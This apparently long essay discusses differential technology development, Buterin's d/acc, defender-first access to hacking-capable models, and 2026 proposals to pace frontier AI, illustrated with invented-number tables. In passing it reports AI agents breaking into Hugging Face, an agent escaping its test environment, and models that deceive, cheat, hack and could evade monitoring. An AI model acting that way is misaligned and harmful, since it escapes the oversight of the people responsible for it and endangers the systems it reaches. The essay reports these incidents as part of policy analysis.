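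Bostrom only partly supports critics of fast AI, because he included superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that getting it early would shorten the gap between other dangerous inventions and the defenses against them. This is a more careful version of what Hoffman argued in 2023, but it depends on superintelligence being about equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If safety research can lower the danger in the meantime, the same principle is a reason to wait. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg thinks disaster is likely if powerful AI arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe, so he sees a clear case for advancing safety methods first.

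*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs et al., 2022) turned the principle into advice for governments and research funders. It distinguishes three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technology changes the risky product, as a watermark changes an AI model's output. Defensive technology protects people from the product without changing it, as a vaccine does. A substitute provides the same benefit with less danger, as solar power does when it replaces coal. The method works only if funders can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), concludes that both are sometimes possible.

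Solar power is the best evidence that a technology can be made to arrive sooner. Sandberg reports that the price of a solar module has fallen about 20 percent with every doubling of total shipments. At that rate, a module costs about 11 percent (0.8¹⁰) of its original price after ten doublings. Early buyers of expensive panels made cheap ones arrive sooner, and a government might do the same for air filters by buying them in bulk. However, solar panels took decades to become cheap, while new frontier AI models arrive months apart.

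Sandberg also gives a reason why starting a defense is easier than stopping a danger. Suppose ten organizations each have a 20 percent chance of deciding to go ahead with a project, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. If the project is a dangerous technology, voluntary restraint will probably fail. If it is a protective one, it will probably find a sponsor. (One sponsor may be enough to develop a vaccine but not to supply a continent with it.)

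His survey of past attempts finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities or when few people want it. They tend to fail when it is cheap, portable and in demand, as the United States found in the 1990s when it tried to limit the spread of encryption software. Frontier training needs large facilities, but demand for it is enormous, and once a developer publishes a model, the model looks much more like encryption software.

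### Buterin's test

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, brought the idea to a much wider audience in November 2023 with *My techno-optimism*, which opens by discussing a manifesto Andreessen published a month earlier. Buterin agrees that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it is harmful, but he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He calls his position d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. The name imitates e/acc, or "effective accelerationism", a movement for speeding up technology in general, and readers sometimes confuse the two.

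Buterin's test is whether a technology makes it easier to protect people than to harm them, without giving a small group control over everyone else. His favorite example is Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade and so, he thinks, helped it survive without a powerful central ruler. Where attack is easy, people tend to accept a strong protector, who may then be impossible to remove.

Air filtration passes both parts easily. A filter removes both natural and engineered viruses from a room, it makes a poor weapon, and an office manager can buy one without permission. It also works against viruses no scientist has seen before, while vaccines usually don't. As an invented example, suppose each infected person would infect 2.5 others. If filters and ventilation prevent half of those infections, the figure falls to 1.25 and the outbreak still grows. If masks and staying home then prevent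 a third of the remainder, it falls to about 0.83 and the outbreak dies out. Filters do little against diseases that spread through food or touch, but they would help a great deal against airborne ones, and today's filters work without AI.

The case for verified software is less clear. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, with a computer checking the proof. A good proof rules out whole classes of flaws, and customers can check it without trusting the vendor. But a proof covers only what the specification mentions, and most old code has no proof. Writing proofs is slow, skilled work that AI can increasingly do, so general AI progress helps more here than with filters. The same skill can also help attackers, because the point where a proof fails is often where the program has a flaw.

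Public fact-checking is the hardest of these examples to judge. Buterin admires Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter) that lets users attach corrections to posts. Its algorithm favors notes that people across the political spectrum approve of over merely popular ones. Suppose 900 of 1,000 left-wing raters like one note but only 50 of 1,000 right-wing raters do, while another note gets 450 likes from each side. The first has more likes, but readers should see the second. Buterin likes that no committee decides what is true, but the platform's owner still runs the system and could change it. Raters also need time, so the first people to see a false post see it without a note, and a convincing fake video may fool the raters too.

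### What he says about slowing AI

In 2023 Buterin was "very uneasy" about slowing technology down, but he made an exception of sorts for AI, which he described as a new type of mind that might overtake humans. He was as worried about who would control it as about how fast it came. In nine polls naming different groups, he asked his followers whether they would prefer a single group to have highly advanced AI with a ten-year head start or everyone to wait ten years. Most people chose the delay in every poll. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist and writer Nielsen (2023) pointed out that people who follow the founder of a decentralized currency are unlikely to vote for centralization.

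The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said that if superintelligence is only about six years away, there is no time to build all these defenses, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous technology. He answered with two measures in a January 2025 update, *d/acc*.

The first is legal liability, mostly for the people who use AI, but possibly also for developers and companies that offer AI services, because they can afford to pay. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system hijacks it to do catastrophic harm, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. This would encourage a cloud company to fix its servers, but it might just bankrupt a small clinic.

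The second is a "soft pause", which Buterin would support only if convinced that liability was not enough. Manufacturers would build a chip into new industrial AI hardware that stops the hardware from running unless it receives a signature every week from each of three international bodies. If the bodies withheld their signatures, the world's available computing power would fall by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so no government could quietly exempt its own military. He prefers this to a plan in which the United States races ahead and then forces limits on China.

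A soft pause would be a strange response to ordinary misuse, though. Software companies would lose most of the computing power they use to search their code for flaws, while a criminal could keep running a downloaded model on a few consumer graphics cards, which the scheme doesn't restrict. A pause makes more sense against AI systems that are escaping control, the threat Buterin has in mind. He calls both measures temporary because he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. His claim that a year of emergency effort could be worth a hundred years of complacency is a guess, but he is clearly not asking to speed up all AI development.

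### Letting defenders go first

A company that has built a model with strong hacking skills can apply the same principle by giving it to defenders first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed such a policy the year before Anthropic tried one with Mythos Preview. Under its plan, developers would promote access to low-risk abilities as widely as possible, manage access to riskier ones through identity checks and monitoring, and deny the most dangerous ones to all but a few users.

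Applicants qualify based on how safely they can use the tool and how much other people depend on them. Software suppliers, security firms and operators of critical infrastructure do well on these criteria. In the paper's example of a high-risk system, small businesses and the general public get no access. The policy therefore passes the first part of Buterin's test but does badly on the second, because a company decides who counts as a defender.

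The length of the head start depends on rivals as well as the developer. Once anyone can download a comparable model, restrictions mostly hinder defenders, and *Asymmetry by Design* suggests promoting wide access at that point. Barry estimates that open-weight models take six to seven months to catch up in cybersecurity.

The table uses invented numbers to show how this affects the organizations left out. In it, defenders need nine months with a model to protect themselves, and criminals get the model three months after anyone makes it public.

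| Who gets the model | Criminals have it | Chosen defenders are safe | Other organizations are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in month 0 | Month 3 | Month 9 | Month 9 |
| Chosen defenders in month 0, everyone in month 6 | Month 9 | Month 9 | Month 15 |
| The same plan, but a rival publishes an equal model in month 2 | Month 5 | Month 9 | Month 11 |

The head start removes the chosen defenders' six months of exposure, or cuts it to four months if a rival disrupts the plan. The other organizations are exposed for six months in every row, because they need nine months of work and start on the same day as the criminals, who need only three.

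Early access protects small organizations only if someone who has it does work on their behalf. If a clinic's software supplier uses it to find and repair flaws, the clinic only has to install the update. This is a good reason to choose suppliers over, say, large banks, which would mainly protect themselves. *Asymmetry by Design* also suggests giving start-ups early access and money to build protective products for critical infrastructure. For the most dangerous models, it proposes that a government or company keep the model to itself and run test attacks on other organizations, so that they learn their weaknesses without getting the tool. This would be of limited use to a clinic that has no one to fix the weaknesses.

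### Tools that serve both sides

Inventors are poor judges of whether they are helping attack or defense. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers translated it and used it to build a stealth bomber.

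Nielsen adds that the obvious definitions don't work. If an offensive technology is one that lets a group kill people in another country, then a vaccine is offensive, since a group could kill people by withholding it. Countries with nuclear weapons often describe them as defensive. Buterin had already conceded in his essay that some technologies would be hard to classify. He argued that unclear cases don't discredit the principle, just as people define freedom differently without giving up on it. His argument is fair for most of his examples, since an air filter is clearly safer to spread than a virus, even without a perfect definition.

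Frontier AI is the main case in this debate, and it is very unclear whether it counts as a protective technology. Sandberg warns that the method is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict, and Bostrom counted technologies that help both sides equally as neutral for security, except in the hands of responsible countries. The principle clearly supports speeding up filters and DNA screening, but it offers very little guidance on whether the next frontier model should come sooner, and a lab could call any model defensive if it wanted to.

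Developers can try to make a model more useful for defense than for attack, but Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro undid only a small part of the model's gain in hacking ability. Controlling who gets the model first has worked better so far.

### Who pays for protection

Suppose a filter costs a café $500 a year and saves the owner $100 in sick days, while customers and the people they would have infected gain $3,000. The total benefit far exceeds the cost, but the owner won't buy the filter because most of the benefit goes to other people. Economists call such shared benefits public goods, and markets supply too little of them. Nielsen points out that Buterin, in his 2023 essay, asks people to build protective things but doesn't explain how building them would be profitable. He adds that the makers of COVID-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world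 would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much.

Buterin's 2025 answer, besides liability, is new ways of sharing out donations. One is quadratic funding, in which a central pool tops up small gifts so that a project's total is the square of the sum of the gifts' square roots:

total = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

where each *c* is one person's gift. A single gift of $100 gets no top-up, since (√100)² is 100. A hundred gifts of $1 become $10,000, because a hundred people evidently benefit. If the pool is too small, every project gets proportionally less. The formula is an invitation to create fake donors, so it depends on proof of identity. Buterin reports another complaint, that it turns into a popularity contest in which obscure software that everyone relies on gets nothing.

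In Buterin's newer proposal, deep funding, jurors answer narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third and by how much. AI models extend the jurors' answers to the whole network of projects, and the models whose answers best match the jurors' get the most weight. Buterin likes narrow questions because people are bad at broad ones. In one well-known study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. The method might suit the open-source programs whose maintainers are now short of help, though someone would still have to provide the money.

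Some of the money for d/acc came from a 2021 windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency, which funded two organizations, CryptoRelief and Balvi. Balvi has funded air-quality monitoring, open-source vaccines, cheap tests, and research into ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs, on condition that the results are open source. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, promoted a start-up program called def/acc alongside an interview with Buterin. Buterin's 2025 update reports progress on vaccines and a first conference day for people in these fields, but gives no sums for the projects or estimate of how much illness or crime they have prevented.

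Several projects from 2025 and 2026 fit the idea without using its name. Unlike a general call for defense, DARPA's software repair contest and the Microsoft researchers' work on DNA screening each had a specific threat to address and a test that could show failure. Anthropic's $35 million in credits for open-source security shows how much it is spending, but not yet how much protection the credits provide.

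### When the first failure is final

Buterin observes that one version of civilization's technology often causes a problem that the next version fixes. London's smog cleared and the ozone layer is recovering, though he stresses that neither happened by itself. In both cases the harm built up over years, so people had time to notice, argue and act. An engineered pandemic might not give them that time, which was also Newton's objection to Zuckerberg.

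Defenders can start before any harm occurs. Sandberg's example is encryption. Large quantum computers would break most of the codes now in use, and cryptographers began building replacements before any such computer existed. People can also install air filters before an outbreak. Preparing early works when people can foresee the type of attack, even if not the details, and it is probably the best argument for d/acc as a response to AI misuse.

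Nielsen is mainly concerned about "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that could destroy civilization, are trivially easy to make once someone knows how, and can't be prepared for. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If some do, he considers it a good start but thinks the only safe policy is not to discover them. Faster science makes it harder to avoid discovering them, regardless of who funds it or why.

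Sandberg doubts that ignorance can last, because no ban he studied was completely effective and somebody eventually builds most things that are possible. If he is right, slowing research in the most dangerous areas only gains time, and how much that time helps depends on whether anyone uses it to put a defense in place.

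## Proposals to pace frontier development

In the second half of 2026, many of the people asking for more time were building frontier models. They mostly wanted to pace development rather than pause it, but they disagreed about what to slow and who should slow it.

### A request for brakes

A group of 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

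Unlike the 2023 letter, this one doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories, who numbered 1,224 by the time of Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, write that society may need the option to gain time for security measures and oversight, and that each company and country is under competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Inspectors and reliable measurements take years to develop, so a government that might want to slow development in 2028 has reason to start preparing now, even if employees give up nothing by signing.

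### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He worried about AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and about the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that democratic countries and their companies agree on limits, and that the United States then seek an arrangement with China.

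His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turns this into an outline for legislation. Its most specific idea is a waiting period during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve the abilities of later ones. The wait would at first be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. Parekh (2026), in the investor newsletter *AI*, explains that government agencies, or outside testers they licensed, would test frontier models, and that the government could block a company from releasing a model or even from training it. Amodei had considered capping the computing power used for research, but now prefers to stop models that reach a certain level of ability without matching safeguards, because that rewards a company for making its models safer.

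The wait would delay the next model by less than its length, since researchers could go on using the previous model in the meantime. Let *W* be the length of the wait and *b* the number of times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. As long as the wait ends before the research is finished, the delay is

*W* × (1 − 1/*b*)

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 90-day wait delays its successor by 30 days. If it makes research ten times as fast, the same wait delays the successor by 81 days. The rule therefore has little effect while AI helps researchers only modestly, but a large one if AI progress starts to accelerate out of control, which is when Amodei wants to slow it down.

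Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. At *b* = 1.5, that is a delay of about five days. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the offer extremely small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates that it would give humanity 84 days over six generations of models, assuming no progress during each wait. If the old model kept working during each wait and *b* were 1.5, the total would be 28 days.

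For misuse, the most important detail is that the waiting period restricts only one use of the new model, inside the company that made it. The company could still sell the model on the first day to customers including hospitals and fraudsters. The wait therefore lengthens the interval between generations without changing how soon criminals or defenders get each one after it is built. It would also be hard to enforce in borderline cases, because research on making a model more reliable often makes it more capable too.

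### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's reply

Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They think it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and cite defense against cyberattacks as one benefit. But they want the companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit.

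Their suggested yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In September he had written that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. In November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next in a passage the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its loss is

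−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and its perplexity is *e* raised to that number. A loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, so on average the model is as unsure as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to commit to a first limit that they won't cross until they have, for example, a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

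Companies split text into tokens differently, so their models' losses can't be compared directly. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the sum in the formula is 90 for both. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.90, while one that splits it into 130 has a loss of 0.69 and seems to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. The LessWrong user Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does.

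Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praises OpenAI for publishing its figures and adds Anthropic's own, but argues that using loss to set a limit has three drawbacks. One is that loss measures only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practices tasks and gets rewarded for success. According to a summary by the Japanese news site oaoage, *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), the other two are that a company can shift the number by changing its training or its test format, and that a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous kind of progress.

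Kaplan has good evidence for the first drawback. The table uses Anthropic's index of overall ability, on which a higher score means a more capable model.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. That seems right, though a company could find more to dispute in a limit based on several judgments than in one based on a single number.

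### Time for whom

| Proposal | What it would slow | Who would enforce it | Main purpose of the extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | Nothing yet; automated AI development if necessary | An international system that doesn't exist yet | Security measures and oversight |
| Amodei's November plan | Use of a much stronger model to build the next one; models without matching safeguards | A government agency, helped by evaluators inside companies | Making AI systems safer and easier to control |
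| OpenAI's limits | Models beyond agreed levels of ability | Nobody named | Showing that people can still monitor the models |

Hospitals, vaccine makers and volunteer programmers have almost no part in any of these plans. The extra time goes mainly to AI companies, so that they can control their own systems. That fits the incidents of July 2026, but it protects against criminals only indirectly. Amodei says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the time. He now says that researchers can learn from current models how to build better-behaved ones. This is a good reason to slow down if the concern is unintended actions, but criminals can still use a well-behaved system to commit fraud.

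### Whether slowing restrains only the responsible

Gates, Saxe and Zuckerberg all argued, in different ways, that slowing down would hold back only careful developers. The US government has made the argument too. When the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance in May 2025 whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. By July 2026 the companies described their own position similarly, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that none of them felt able to slow down alone.

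An example with invented numbers can illustrate the objection more precisely than its advocates usually do. Leading labs are expected to reach a dangerous new capability in month 0, and open-weight developers will match it in month 6. Protection takes 9 months from the day the capability first appears. The leading labs then decide to pause for 3 months.

| Case | Leading labs have it | Criminals have it | Protection is in place | Months exposed |
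|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Pause; open-weight developers keep to their schedule | 3 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| The same, but defenders do three months' work during the pause | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Pause; open-weight developers fall back as well | 3 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| The same, but defenders do three months' work during the pause | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The objection is entirely correct in the second row, where the pause delays defenders but not criminals, so the exposure doubles. In the last row, the pause removes the exposure. The two rows differ in whether open-weight developers depend on the leaders and whether anyone does useful work during the pause.

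Open-weight developers probably depend partly on the leaders. They can see which methods work and train on a stronger model's output, though both help less as they catch up. But they also do their own research, so the truth is likely between the two cases. The objection also depends on how many developers slow down.

A pause by one company would have very little effect on misuse, good or bad. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, the frontier would be at OpenAI, and criminals and defenders would get their next tools at about the same time as they would have otherwise. Defenders would lose only whatever defensive work Anthropic would have done with its next model.

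Leading companies have nevertheless slowed down on their own for short periods. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its test environment, "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These examples suggest that a company can slow down alone for weeks but probably not for years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) interprets the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends as a sign of commercial pressure.

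Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do. He supports SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness") and counts Buterin and Mowshowitz as fellow supporters. Someone who shares his estimate of the danger can reasonably accept this position. Supporters hope that a leading company's decision to stop would alarm governments into acting, but nobody has tested this.

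The objection also depends on the assumption that responsible developers are not the source of the harm. That is mostly true for fraud but mostly false for unintended actions by AI agents, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to one of the best-known AI companies, which has a large safety staff. Slowing such a company makes an accident on its own machines less likely, even if no other developer slows down.

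A national law binding every American developer would stop them from overtaking one another, which would remove most of the commercial pressure that Amodei describes. The government has already shown that it can hold companies back. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its abilities to be similar. But both restrictions applied to release, and a company can keep training its next model while it waits for permission to sell the current one.

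Congress would still have to pass such a law. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but a bill also needs the president's signature, and his administration has been trying to curtail state AI laws. Axios' *AI leaders beg* reports that the president's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) instead asks why anyone should let the industry regulate itself, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

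The suspicion is fair, since a leading company gains if everyone is frozen in place, but some details of Amodei's proposal point the other way. He wants the government to be able to stop Anthropic's own training runs, and he would leave states free to pass stricter laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to shield itself would be unlikely to ask for that. Karpf's question about who sets the pace also has an easy answer, since someone other than Amodei could set it.

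A national rule's more serious weakness is that it does not bind Moonshot. The AI researcher Nora Belrose predicted in her 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause without worldwide enforcement would send the least cautious researchers to countries that had not paused, or to illegal labs that rented computing power abroad. Mowshowitz reports Amodei's reply that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways. Amodei supports three bills to tighten control of advanced chips. Parrack and Lifland disagreed about how much time the lead in computing power provides, but on either estimate, a delay of some months under a national rule would be safer than one of several years.

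A national slowdown would do less against criminals. American open-weight models would arrive later, but a fraud gang would download a Chinese one instead. As long as Chinese models trail the frontier by only a few months, the slowdown could leave the public somewhat worse off if nobody uses the extra time for defensive work, as in the second row of the table.

If China and the United States agreed to slow down and could verify each other's compliance, the objection would be much weaker. Fraudsters depend on published models, so an agreement that covered every developer near the frontier would delay them too. It could still miss secret projects, and it could not recall models already in circulation.

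Chinese leaders have at least said they care about control. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car whose driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. This is easy to say, and a government that believed it might still prefer the other country to slow down first. In his November essay, Amodei praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. A hotline is useful in an emergency, but it doesn't commit either country to slowing its AI training.

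Verification is the hard part. Inspectors could probably find the few enormous clusters where frontier training takes place, as Toner notes, but they would also need to know what was happening inside them. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to find this out within American companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three things they might track: how much AI research AI does by itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Tracking any of these would require access to internal records. METR could not publish most of the evidence behind its finding of faster progress at Anthropic because the company feared helping competitors. Neither government seems likely to give the other's inspectors more freedom than METR had.

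### Grace's case for trying

Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people are too quick to dismiss slowing AI development. Her essay appeared three months before the first call for a pause, when even many people who feared AI could cause human extinction thought slowing down was a naive idea.

She argues from history that societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines for about three decades, although the infection kills roughly half a million people a year. Biologists halted some early recombinant DNA experiments and then agreed on rules for the rest. Both examples show that restraint is possible, and the first shows that it can be a terrible mistake. They are weaker evidence about AI, because no company expected a strep A vaccine to earn the trillions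 of dollars that AI might.

Grace also questions whether AI development is an arms race at all. The winner of an ordinary race gains something, but if the winner's system is likely to kill everyone, racing is foolish whatever the other side does. The table shows how the reasoning changes, again with invented numbers. Its figures are what one country gains when it and another country each choose to race or slow down. In the dangerous case, the chance of losing everything is 40 percent if one country races and 50 percent if both do.

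| | Gain from slowing | Gain from racing |
|---|---|---|
| No danger, and the other country slows | 10 | 15 |
| No danger, and the other country races | 5 | 8 |
| Danger, and the other country slows | 10 | 9 |
| Danger, and the other country races | 3 | 4 |

If there were no danger, racing would always be the better choice, as in the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described. Given the danger, a country should race only if it expects the other to race. Each country therefore needs good evidence that the other is slowing down, rather than more generosity. This is the best argument for building the tools requested in the July letter before anyone agrees to use them.

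The argument depends on both governments believing in the danger, and it applies far better to loss of control than to ordinary misuse. No country expects fraud or hacked hospitals to destroy it, so for those harms the first two rows are more accurate, and governments are still tempted to race.

Grace makes a humbler point that seems to me the most useful one.

Researchers, companies and regulators can each slow frontier development somewhat on their own, without a comprehensive treaty. Researchers can decline certain projects, a company can spend an extra month on testing, and a regulator can ask for more evidence. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 were of this kind.

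### What happens when a pause ends

Belrose, who worked on interpreting AI models at the research group EleutherAI, had two further objections to a pause. One was that progress would surge when the pause ended. Chip makers would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better methods in the meantime, so the first model after the pause could be far stronger than the last one before it.

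In Gan's scenario, a company's computing power quadruples every year. After a one-year halt in training, its next model could use four times as much computing power as the last one, along with a year's worth of new methods. Without the halt, people might have encountered two or three models of intermediate strength and learned something from each. A sudden jump could be worse for defenders than steady progress, because several new dangers would arrive together.

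This is a strong argument against a pause with a fixed end date and no plan for what follows, but a weaker one against pacing. Pachocki wants successive limits, each with its own conditions, and Amodei would test models as they reach each level of ability, so in principle no developer could jump several levels at once. It is less certain that a government would hold to those steps after a long wait, with companies pressing to use their idle chips. But a waiting period of 60 to 90 days leaves little time for a surge to build up.

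Her other objection was that safety researchers need to work with strong models. They learn by building a system, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. During a pause they would have only older models and theory, and she thought theory without such feedback had achieved little.

Amodei largely agrees with her about 2023. He compares safety research on the models of that time to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks this has changed because current models can deceive, cheat and hack, which makes them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, researchers would have enough to study for an extra year or two. The July attack alone produced more records than its investigators could read in six days.

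Belrose could reply that every generation of researchers finds its own models informative, and that the models of 2029 may make those of 2026 seem primitive. That may well be true, and if so, a very long pause would teach researchers less each year. But a delay of a few months would sacrifice little experience and give people time to absorb what they already have.

### Slower training, faster repair

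Pacing and faster defensive use don't compete for the same hours. Take generations of models every 6 months, criminals who get each new capability after 3 months and protection that takes 9, so that people are always exposed. The share of time exposed changes as follows:

| Change | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Generations arrive every 9 months | 67% |
| Protection takes 6 months | 50% |
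| Both | 33% |

Amodei's waiting period would suit such a combination, since it keeps a new model out of capability research but allows it to do other work. During those 60 to 90 days, a company could take some of the computing power it would have used on the next model and use it to repair the software that hospitals and utilities depend on. For a sense of scale, Amodei says Anthropic's training delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix over 18,000 security issues.

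Those issues were in Anthropic's own systems, which it could repair itself. The open-source maintainers who had more than 4,000 reports of unpatched flaws in November needed people to check findings and test patches, and a company with spare staff could lend them some. A regulator could make a company's permission to train its next model depend partly on whether it had resolved the flaws its last model found.

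Slower training would also postpone any model that writes much better patches or finds a vaccine that has eluded researchers. The delay would harm defenders most where a lack of AI ability is holding them back, and would matter little where they are waiting for reviewers, factories or hospital technicians. An agency with the power to extend the delay would therefore need to ask software maintainers and public health officials what is holding them up, and to ask AI companies whether their models are under control.
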